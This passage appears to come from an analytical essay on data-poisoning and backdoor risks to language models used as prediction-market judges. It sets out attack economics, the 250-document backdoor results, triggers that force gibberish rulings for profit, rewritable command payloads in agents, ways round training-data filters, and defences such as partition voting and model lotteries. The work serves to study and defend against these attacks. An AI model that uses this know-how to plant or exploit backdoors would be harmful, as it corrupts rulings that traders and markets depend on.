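No one has measured all four probabilities for a real market, so the following figures are invented. Say the model has a 50% chance of learning the text, a 20% chance of being the model chosen, a 4% chance that the use arises and a 50% chance that the poison then works. Multiplying these gives the attack a 0.2% chance of success. If a rigged ruling would bring in $2 million, the attack is worth $4,000 on average, so it isn't worth trying at a cost of $20,000.

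| Invented case | Chance of success | Gain from success | Expected gain before costs | After costs of $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unforeseen use | 0.2% | $2 million | $4,000 | −$16,000 |
| A backdoor that would serve in 50 such uses | 0.2% for each | $2 million each | $200,000 | +$180,000 |
| One use that the attacker can foresee with 80% confidence | 4% | $2 million | $80,000 | +$60,000 |
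| One unforeseen use in a much larger market | 0.2% | $200 million | $400,000 | +$380,000 |

The first row quantifies Hall's argument, and the other rows show what would overturn it. With a generic backdoor, one whose payload is useful in many settings, the attacker poisons the model once and waits for any of the 50 uses to occur. Five would be enough to break even.

That second row overstates the attacker's prospects, though. The chance that any of the 50 uses pays out is at most 10%, so the attacker will most likely lose the whole $20,000. A gang with one attempt might not accept those odds, but a government or a well-funded trading firm could make many such bets. The uses also aren't independent, because a market will probably drop the model after one outrageous ruling, before the other 49 uses.

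The result is just as sensitive to the cost. If the poisoning cost $500 instead of $20,000, even the single unforeseen use would be profitable. Some poisoning costs even less, like the $60 domain purchase that Carlini and colleagues described. But spending on web pages may be the smaller part of the cost, because an attacker also risks prosecution. A 5% chance of a $400,000 penalty adds $20,000 to the expected cost.

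An early cutoff lowers only one of the four chances, that the use arises as the attacker guessed, and doesn't reduce how much a successful attack would gain. A market could therefore cap the stakes on contracts that an AI model decides, which would fit Hall's advice to start with small ones.

### What could someone have foreseen?

The 4% in the first row is a guess about the attacker's foresight, and for many contracts it is much too low. Anyone could have predicted in 2024 that people would bet on the November 2028 US presidential election. Large companies report earnings every quarter, and many contracts recur every month with only the date changed. Markets will keep opening contracts on who controls a town for as long as a war lasts. Insurers also reuse wording for years, so somebody could have guessed long before *Snell* that a court would eventually have to decide what "landscaping"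 means.

The attacker can't learn the exact question from any of this. Hanneke and colleagues mention an intermediate attack, the subpopulation attack, in which the attacker knows only the group of inputs the question will come from. Knowing the group could be enough to attack a language model. In the example of the 200 obscure topics, the attacker needed to know the topic, but the wording of the question made no difference. A trader who expects a disputed election in a particular country could publish pages about how reliable its electoral commission is, years before any contract exists.

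The trader doesn't have to know in advance which candidate to favour, either. Anyone can buy either side on a prediction market, so the trader only needs to know something about the judge that other traders don't. For example, if the poison makes the model trust the commission too much, the trader can wait for the commission to declare a winner and then bet on that candidate.

The use of LLMs as judges has become foreseeable. Before 2023, few people would have expected a language model to decide who gets paid under a contract. Hall's essay publicly proposed it in January 2026. The model in the election example predates that proposal, with a training cutoff of June 2025. But if a model's cutoff were in late 2026, an attacker could have read the essay, picked an election and started publishing poisoned text before the cutoff. So premise 2 becomes weaker with every new generation of models,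 even if each contract names a model that was frozen before the contract existed.

An early training cutoff still protects well against poisoning on subjects nobody could have foreseen, such as a company that didn't exist yet, a candidate who was unknown until the year of the election, or the peculiar wording of one private contract. An attacker might try to cover every possibility, but then each topic gets a smaller share of the poison. For a market, an early cutoff offers little protection if a well-informed person at the time of the cutoff would have listed the contract's subject among, say, the hundred most likely to attract large bets.

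### Drawing the judge by lot

A market can make its choice of judge harder to predict. For example, it could list ten frozen models in advance and draw one by public lottery after the question is fixed. An attacker who had poisoned one of the models would then have a one in ten chance of that model being drawn.

The lottery helps most where the choice of model would otherwise be obvious, such as when the market always uses the same developer's latest model. With the earlier figures, a foreseen use would be worth $400,000 to an attacker who was certain which model would judge it. The lottery reduces that to $40,000, which is still twice the cost of the attack, so the lottery would not be enough by itself. It also prevents people who write contracts from tailoring the question to a particular model's quirks, because they don't know which model will answer.

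Traders would have to study ten models instead of one and bet on the mixture, which would reduce the predictability that Hall wanted.

Chornomaz and colleagues reach their √(dη) limit with an algorithm that picks its rule at random, favoring rules that fit the data well. They prove that an algorithm can give the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers beforehand. Drawing one finished model at random lacks this protection, because an attacker who knew the result in advance would poison that model. The draw must therefore happen after the freeze date of every model on the list and use a source of randomness that nobody can predict or influence.

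A lottery gives no protection if all ten models contain the same poison. An attacker who publishes web pages isn't targeting a single developer's model, because every developer's crawler can collect the same pages.

### Asking several models

Judge Newsom suggested asking several models instead of one. If three models each have a 5% chance of giving a rigged answer, and the majority decides, at least two must fail for the result to be rigged. When the failures are independent, this happens 0.725% of the time, about a seventh of the risk from a single model. When all three have learned the same poison and fail on the same questions, the majority fails 5% of the time, as often as a single model.

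Real models probably fall somewhere in between. If one percentage point of each model's 5% comes from poison they all share and the rest is independent, a majority of three fails about 1.5% of the time. Adding more models to the market can't bring that figure below 1%. Beyond a handful of models, reducing what they have in common is more useful than adding another.

Models have a good deal in common because developers draw on the same public archives, and some train new models on text that older ones wrote. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a poisoning attack that succeeded on several models, regardless of which of two other models had generated the poisoned training text. Attackers also don't need access to the model they are targeting. According to Cinà and colleagues, they can design poison against a model of their own, and under mild conditions it is likely to work on another one.

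A market that relies on independent opinions should therefore use models with different training data, and choosing models from different companies is a poor way to ensure that. Different cutoffs would help against recent poison. If one of the three models finished training in 2023 and another in 2024, only the third could have been trained on pages published in 2025.

### Splitting the training data

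A developer can go further and make the models independent by design. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi turn voting into a mathematical guarantee. Their method, partition voting, works as follows:

1. A hash function turns each training document into a number, and the number decides which group the document joins. Only the document's own content counts, so adding one document can't move another.
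2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All the models answer the question, and the most common answer wins.

One poisoned document can affect only one group, and so only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The attacker therefore can't change the result without adding more documents than half the lead, with a small correction for ties.

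Experimenters have planted backdoors in language models with as few as 250 documents, so a market might ask for a guarantee against that many. Those documents could switch 250 votes from the winning answer to the runner-up, which would shrink the lead by 500. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives the general rule that withstanding k changes takes a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes, or 501 here. With 501 models, the vote would have to be unanimous, and with 1,000 it would have to be at least 751 to 249.

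The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the question, the method and all the other training data, so it doesn't need premise 1 or premise 2. Hanneke and colleagues use the same idea to prove their bound of 42ηd. They split the data into seven times as many groups as there are examples the attacker can alter, so the attacker can affect only about a seventh of the voters. The rest of the proof shows that the unpoisoned voters, each trained on a small group, seldom make enough mistakes of their own to make the vote come out wrong.

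The method is weaker when a task is hard to learn from a small group of examples. On MNIST, a set of easily learned handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number was nine, because recognising photographs takes many more examples and the data couldn't be divided into as many groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a similar limit for any defence. If an answer takes n clean examples to learn, a defence could withstand at most roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. For example, if a topic appears in one document out of 2,000 and a model needs to see it at least once, n is about 2,000, so the limit for a million documents would be about 500.

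If the 400 billion words that Newsom mentioned for GPT-3.5 Turbo were divided among 501 language models, each would get about 800 million, too few to train a good judge of contracts. Computing power for training is less of an obstacle, since each model sees only a small part of the data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, also used smaller models, and trained sixteen of them in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one. However, the sixteen models took two minutes to give answers for 50,000 images, while the large one took fifteen seconds.

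Ghitu and Wicker avoid the shortage of data by splitting only the post-training data. They took a small language model that someone else had pretrained, divided 50,000 examples of software commands into 500 groups of 100, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each group. For the median test question, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples to produce a different valid command, which is almost the maximum possible when 500 copies vote on the answer. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single graphics processor, a delay that could be acceptable for a market that settles one dispute a month.

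But all 500 copies share the same pretrained base. If somebody poisoned the base, every copy may have inherited the poison, and a unanimous vote would not rule that out. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning examples, whereas the argument from dates is mostly about text from the open web, which enters during pretraining.

Even where the guarantee applies, it means only that the poison didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong. The guarantee is also weakest when the vote is close. If 501 models split 260 to 241, the lead of 19 protects against only nine added documents. The market's operator could at least see the lead by counting the votes, so a contract could accept the models' answer when the lead is above 500 and send everything else to a human panel.

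Wang and Feizi mention a variant called Temporal Aggregation, which groups the training data by when it was collected and trains a separate model on each period. The guarantee covers poisoning that starts too late or doesn't last long enough. If the judge were built this way, a trader who thought of the election in early 2025 and published for three months would affect only the models trained on data from those months. To control the models' combined vote, the trader would have had to start years earlier, when the election was harder to foresee, and keep publishing.

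## How little poison is enough, and does it survive later training?

Judge Newsom's second reason for not fearing poisoned models was that nobody could secretly add enough text to hundreds of billions of words to make a difference. Early pretraining experiments did not rule this out, because they gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data, typically 0.1%, which is a lot of text when the training set is huge. Later experiments showed that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. It is less clear whether such poison survives post-training, or whether so little text could bias a model's judgement rather than cause an obvious malfunction.

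### 250 documents

To find out how much poison an attacker needs as models grow, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest were trained on 260 billion tokens. At the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and double the usual amount, to vary the data while keeping the size fixed. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran every combination three times.

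The backdoor was a crude one, meant to make a model write gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then measured the perplexity of its output, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training.

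The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the backdoor's success depended on that share, it should have been weaker in the larger models. At the 0.1% that earlier work assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from intermediate versions its developers had published. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. It also made little difference whether they added the poison a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway, or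 almost at the end.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In each case, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the model switch language more than 80% of the time. The number of poisoned examples needed to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests also stayed about the same when the clean data grew a hundredfold.

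The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters, reports that none of its 161 fine-tuning runs succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data. Success became common only from about 1,000, and near that boundary the outcome depended on the run's random seed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent run a malicious command, and 250 poisoned documents had no effect. The general finding is that the required number barely grows with the size of the training set, but the figure of 250 applies to making a model produce gibberish.

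### A fixed number or a fixed share?

A likely reason for the fixed number is that nobody else uses the trigger. If a string appears only in the attacker's documents, adding another billion clean documents won't contradict what the model learned about it. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The result is consistent with the theorem of Gao and colleagues that learning remains possible when the poisoned share shrinks towards zero, because that theorem covers only questions drawn from the same source as the clean data. It does not cover a question containing a string that no honest author writes.

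The share still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The constants changed with the model's size and the length of training, but for a given model the damage depended on the poisoned share. So an attacker who wanted to ruin a model this way would have to publish more poisoned text as training sets grew.

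A rigged judge would fall between these cases. The losing trader in the election example wants the model to lean towards one side on a subject that other people also write about, so the clean data does contain evidence against the poison. We can't tell from backdoor experiments how much poison it would take to make the model lean that way.

### Four attacks on a finished chatbot

Souly and colleagues measured most of their backdoors before any post-training. A year earlier, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues had put their models through post-training too. They pre-trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot using only clean data, training it first on good answers and then on pairs of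 better and worse answers. The poison imitated chats, but in formats different from the finished chatbot's, since a real attacker wouldn't know that format.

| Attack | Intended behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service | Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, with gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Survived, and models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
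| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one named thing to another | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

The jailbreak may have failed because safety training teaches a model to refuse the requests the backdoor was meant to let through. But the trigger still changed the poisoned models' answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently, in which case a more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

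They repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of the data (a million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents, or roughly 170,000 and 420,000 tokens. The amount of poison needed for a gibberish backdoor was therefore in the same range in both experiments, although they used different models and data and the backdoor also had to survive post-training in the first.

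Zhang and colleagues consider it practical to poison even 0.1% of the training data. They take Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, multiply it by Wikipedia's share of their training data, and get up to 0.27%. But Wikipedia would block anyone who edited on that scale, and a trader is more likely to manage a million tokens than the 100 million needed for 0.1%. With a million tokens, Zhang and colleagues tested only an attack that makes the model produce gibberish.

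### Changing a preference without a trigger

Belief manipulation is the attack most like rigging a judge, because it affects anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and picked at random which product in each pair the model should prefer. They also planted the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

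For each of the 100 comparisons, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 questions, each with one answer that favoured the attacker's choice and one that didn't. They put 40 of the questions, with the attacker's answers, into the poison and used the other 10 to test the finished chatbot. They counted a success if the chatbot gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the other one. Poisoned chatbots favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean ones did, on both products and facts.

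The test questions were new to the chatbot, but it had been trained on 40 other questions with the same pairs of names. The test therefore showed that the bias carried over to new wordings, but not whether it would carry over to a new subject, such as a third brand of printer. The poison was also very repetitive. The attacker had 100 million tokens to fill, or at least 25,000 for each training question, which is enough to repeat a short exchange hundreds of times.

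In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with much less poison. They used three of the same product pairs, including Boeing and Airbus, and trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each model's data contained poison about one pair, at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. For the largest model, 0.001% was about half a million tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. That amount raised the rate at which the model preferred the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 63.7%.

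Converting the percentages into tokens makes it possible to compare models that read similar amounts of poison but very different amounts of clean text:

| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | About 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
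| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | About 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

After pretraining, about the same number of poisoned tokens had about the same effect in both models, although the larger one was trained on eleven times as much text. This suggests that the fixed-number rule may extend to preferences, even on subjects that other people write about. The evidence is thin because it comes from three pairs of companies and fairly small models.

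Most of the bias disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions, and the larger models lost more of it. At 1.3 billion parameters and 0.001% poison, the shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3, which amounts to one or two questions in 60. Poison without labels marking questions and answers had no effect on the largest model after instruction tuning, even at 0.1%.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' result. Their attacker used one or two million poisoned tokens for each comparison, against as many as 52 million in Graf and colleagues' largest model, yet the bias survived longer post-training. The studies also differed in their instruction data, pretraining data and range of model sizes, and the two papers don't show which difference mattered. The answer would matter a good deal for the election judge, because a trader could make money from an 11-point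 lean, but a two-point lean would change the ruling only if the dispute was already close to even.

### What the attackers named in advance

Researchers were poisoning language models with small numbers of examples well before these experiments. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) attacked a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They added 50 examples to a training set of about 67,000 so that the model would call any sentence positive if it mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die". When the poisoned examples contained the film's title, the attack worked on every negative test sentence. When the researchers left the title out to hide the attack, it still worked on 49%.

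*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used about 100 poisoned examples to do the same to a model that could follow instructions, again with the phrase "James Bond". Wan and colleagues tested the poisoned model on 13 tasks it had not trained on, such as detecting hate speech and judging product reviews. A model with 3 billion parameters mislabelled 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond. The rate was 55.6% in a version that was harder to detect because every poisoned example carried a correct label.

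In both papers the attacker had to pick the phrase before training. Even the hidden examples that never mentioned the film were found by searching for text that would affect that title. This supports premise 1 (an attacker who wants to aim poison at a use has to know of that use) only in a narrower form. Wan and colleagues' attacker needed to know the name that would appear in the text, but not what anyone would ask the model to do with that text. The poison carried over from film reviews to hate speech because both contained the same name.

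The trader in the election example might therefore have needed to know only that the electoral commission's name would come up.

### What later training removes

Clean training weakens backdoors, though how quickly depends on the kind of training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took more training than the last. The backdoors all worked almost perfectly at the start, but they faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, and the researchers had too few runs to explain why.

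The continued training also made one backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. Clean training quickly stopped this, while the real trigger kept working for longer. A backdoor planted early in training may therefore end up weaker but also harder to discover by accident.

Training that contradicts the planted behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. These examples never mentioned the trigger, but the researchers could target the planted behaviour because they knew the backdoor made the models answer in German. A developer who doesn't know that a model has been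 poisoned to trust one country's electoral commission too much has no reason to write training examples about it.

Ordinary post-training can leave part of a backdoor in place. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports on agents that had learned a backdoor through fine-tuning. Further training on clean examples cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter model. Then, after 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%. For a version of the backdoor designed to persist, the final rates were 81% and 74%.

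So the months between the training cutoff and the freeze date probably help the defender if the new data is clean, but developers can't count on them to remove all of the poisoning.

### Can developers filter the poison out?

A developer could try to find the poison and remove it from the training data. Wan and colleagues flagged the examples that the model found hardest to learn, since poison tends to conflict with the rest of the data. Removing the hardest 6.3% of the training set eliminated half of the poison. After retraining on the rest, the model still mislabelled 35.2% of the targeted texts, and its ordinary accuracy dropped by three points. If the model used to flag examples had trained for longer, the developer would have had to discard more than half of the data to remove the same amount of poison.

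Wallace and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2020. Their methods easily found about half of the poisoned examples, but finding 90% would have meant inspecting a large part of the training set. Both groups also tried stopping training early, which works because models learn the poison more slowly than the ordinary examples. In Wan and colleagues' test, stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the attack's success from 92.8% to 21.4%, but it also lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, which is more than a company that has paid for a large model will want to give up.

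Finding half of the poison helps more if the attacker can't easily replace it. But when an attack needs a fixed number of documents, such as 250, an attacker who expects to lose half can publish 500.

Filters for pretraining data work differently, because developers use them mainly to discard low-quality pages. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They took pages from a public web archive, replaced real comments with poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the filters of an open training set. About 3.4% of all pages had comments. The poisoned comment survived text extraction on 72% of those pages, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived passed the filters. An attempt on a random page therefore had a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

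At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. That is far more work than writing 250 documents, although software can post comments automatically. Even when the researchers left the original comments in place, only 7.2% of pages passed the filters, so the filters were rejecting most of these pages for reasons other than the poison.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from crude poison, such as gibberish, but kept about two thirds of the claims that one company was better than another. This is a problem for a market that wants an unbiased judge. The backdoor that needs the fewest documents is also the easiest to remove, while an opinion in normal prose looks like other opinions on the web. Zhang and colleagues had expected belief manipulation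 to get past most filters.

More elaborate detectors have not solved the problem. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that graded each training example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. *Phantom Transfer*, whose attack worked across several models, also tested defences that filter or paraphrase the data. In one defence, the researchers told a language model the attack's target and method before it reviewed the samples. The paper concludes that poisoning can survive such defences.

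### How far the results reach

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while leading developers train on trillions. Souly and colleagues found no growth in the required number of poisoned documents as the training data grew about twentyfold, and almost no growth in fine-tuning as the data grew a hundredfold. A training set of 26 trillion tokens would be a hundred times larger than their largest. The trend shows no sign of reversing, but it is weak evidence about models so much bigger than those tested. Graf and colleagues' larger models lost more of the planted preference after instruction tuning, which is a reason for caution about assuming that such preferences would persist in bigger models.

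Post-training is another gap in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues used two fairly short stages, whereas a commercial developer's post-training may last months, with far more data and long periods of reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

These models' tasks were also very different from a judge's. Gibberish and German are easy to recognise, and a model either produces them or doesn't. In both belief tests, a model chose between two prepared answers with no documents or other evidence to weigh. The election judge would have the contract, the prompt and a stack of news reports, and a good model might give those so much weight that a bias from pretraining had no effect. If the reports contradicted each other, the bias might decide the outcome.

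The argument from dates depends most on timing, which these experiments barely test. The researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, just before training. Someone who published a page in 2022 to influence a model trained in 2025 would have needed the page to stay online or in an archive, and to pass filters that did not exist when they wrote it. Rewriting the training text would have been enough to break a gibberish attack that looked sound in 2022.

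If a poisoned page gets into the training data, its age probably doesn't matter much. When a developer shuffles the data, the model reads, on average, as much clean text after a page from 2022 as after one from 2025. Old pages may even have an advantage, because web archives contain many duplicates. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training data might therefore have to write fewer.

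## Can a backdoor planted early be given its purpose later?

A page published in 2022 could have helped to plant a backdoor that somebody finds a use for in 2026, even though nobody publishing in 2022 had a 2026 election contract in mind. This possibility hardly matters if premise 4 holds, that is, if poison planted without a particular use in mind is of little value for that use.

An attacker who plants a backdoor can leave up to three decisions for later: which use of the model to target, when to trigger the backdoor, and what it makes the model do (the payload). The attacker can choose the use later if the payload would do damage in almost any job. They can choose the timing later if the trigger is a secret string, because they can put it in front of the model on any day. The payload is harder to choose later because the model has to learn it during training.

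### Blocking a ruling

Zhang and colleagues' chatbots wrote gibberish whenever a certain string appeared, which is the simplest kind of generic backdoor. Suppose somebody published a few hundred pages in 2024 to plant such a backdoor in future models, perhaps as a prank, and the election judge learned it in training. In October 2026, the judge reads a stack of news reports. The trader who is about to lose has bought the string from the person who planted it and gets it into one of the reports, for instance through a reader's comment that the software copies along with the article. The judge then writes nonsense instead of naming a winner.

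The backdoor can't favour a candidate, but whoever holds the losing shares can benefit from using it to block the ruling. How much they gain depends on the contract's terms for a missing ruling. Suppose a trader paid 60 cents each for a million shares in the losing candidate, and each share would have paid $1 if that candidate had won. If the contract cancels all bets when there is no ruling, the trader gets $600,000 back instead of nothing. If it pays 50 cents to both sides, anyone who knows the string can wait until the losing shares cost 5 cents, buy them and block the ruling for a tenfold return.

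A market can remove most of this incentive by sending a failed ruling to another model or a human panel and never refunding the trades. The trader would then gain only a delay and a different judge, which still helps if the panel is easier to bribe.

Using the string also reveals it. Everyone can see that the ruling is gibberish, and anyone who can run the model can find the report containing the string by leaving out one report at a time until the output makes sense again. Every market can then search for the string, so the attacker should expect to use it only once.

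### Choosing the winner

A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish is equally disruptive in any dispute, but one that makes it rule for a particular candidate is useful only in that candidate's dispute. The prankster in 2024 couldn't have taught the model to name a candidate who had not yet entered politics.

A fixed answer such as "yes" would suit many contracts, since a trader who knows that the trigger produces a "yes" can buy that side. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted a similar backdoor in models that labelled messages as safe or unsafe. With the trigger present, the smallest model (1 billion parameters) labelled all of the harmful test messages safe, the largest (70 billion) labelled 96% of them safe, and an 8-billion-parameter model labelled 15% safe. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the exact task and one-word answers, whereas someone poisoning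 web pages in 2024 would have had to guess whether a judge in 2026 would answer with "yes", a candidate's name or a page of reasons.

A market can also catch a fixed answer by asking the judge opposite versions of the question. If the judge answers yes to both "Did the incumbent win?" and "Did the challenger win?", it is broken, whatever the cause.

The most useful backdoor for an attacker would make the model obey whatever instructions came with the trigger, because the attacker could then decide later what to make the model do. Nobody has shown that poisoned web data can plant a backdoor like this that survives post-training. In the closest test by Zhang and colleagues, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety.

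### A payload that the attacker can rewrite

Hu and colleagues found a way to postpone the payload without making the model learn anything complicated. They targeted a command-line agent, a model that carries out tasks by typing commands that a computer runs. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training: good examples, preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The attacker knew nothing about the models' design or their post-training.

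The planted behaviour was a single fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which is an ordinary part of the victim's own work. They ran each finished agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger. The table shows averages over three training runs.

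| Model size | Ordinary trigger, single try | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least one of 32 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The success rate rose with model size in every column and showed no sign of levelling off, but results varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-try success rate ranged from 24% to 84%. The ordinary trigger worked just as well on file paths that were not in the poisoned data. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

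The months of post-training after the cutoff gave no protection here. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try figure for the ordinary trigger was 30%, because the model had not yet learned to work in the agent's format. The first stage of clean post-training taught it the format, and the figure rose to 92%.

The result matters for the argument from dates because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time without touching the model. Someone could plant the command in 2024, read the election contract in January 2026 and write the script in October, once it was clear which ruling would pay. The weights would stay fixed, as premise 3 requires, but the attacker would have chosen the payload after the use decision. The attacker would only need to keep control of the web address.

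Hall's judge reads a prompt and a list of sources, so it doesn't need a command line. Without one, a command it wrote would spoil the ruling but wouldn't run. But a market might prefer an agent that looks for evidence itself. If that agent could run commands on the machine that records the ruling, the attacker's script might replace the ruling with any other. Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run, for instance by isolating the agent, allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures would barely restrict a judge, because it needs few commands.

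The attacker's chances also depend on the number of tries. A coding agent used by thousands of people gives the attacker thousands of tries, but a judge may run only once, and the rare string has a 1.8% chance of working in a single run. More tries would not help much. In 32 tries per prompt, the string worked at least once on only 10.5% of prompts, whereas it would have done so on 44% if every prompt had carried the same 1.8% risk. The backdoor must therefore have worked repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the rest. An attacker with a private copy of the model could search for surrounding text that makes the string work, but would control little of that text in practice, because the contract fixes the prompt and other people write most of the evidence.

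Few attackers could plant as much poison as this experiment used, about 100 million tokens. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. But that figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. Hu and colleagues also limit their claim to fixed strings. They leave open whether poison could plant a behaviour that adapts to what the model finds, which would be needed to produce a slanted but believable ruling.

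### Backdoors that only the trainer can plant

Theorists have shown that an attacker who trains the model can plant a backdoor without deciding on any of its payload in advance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants for years.

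The construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. The model contains a hidden check for a valid signature in the input, which only the holder of the key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the model cannot practically find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. Someone who sees a doctored application can't use it to make another, so this backdoor remains useful after its first use, unlike the gibberish string. It can also survive further training.

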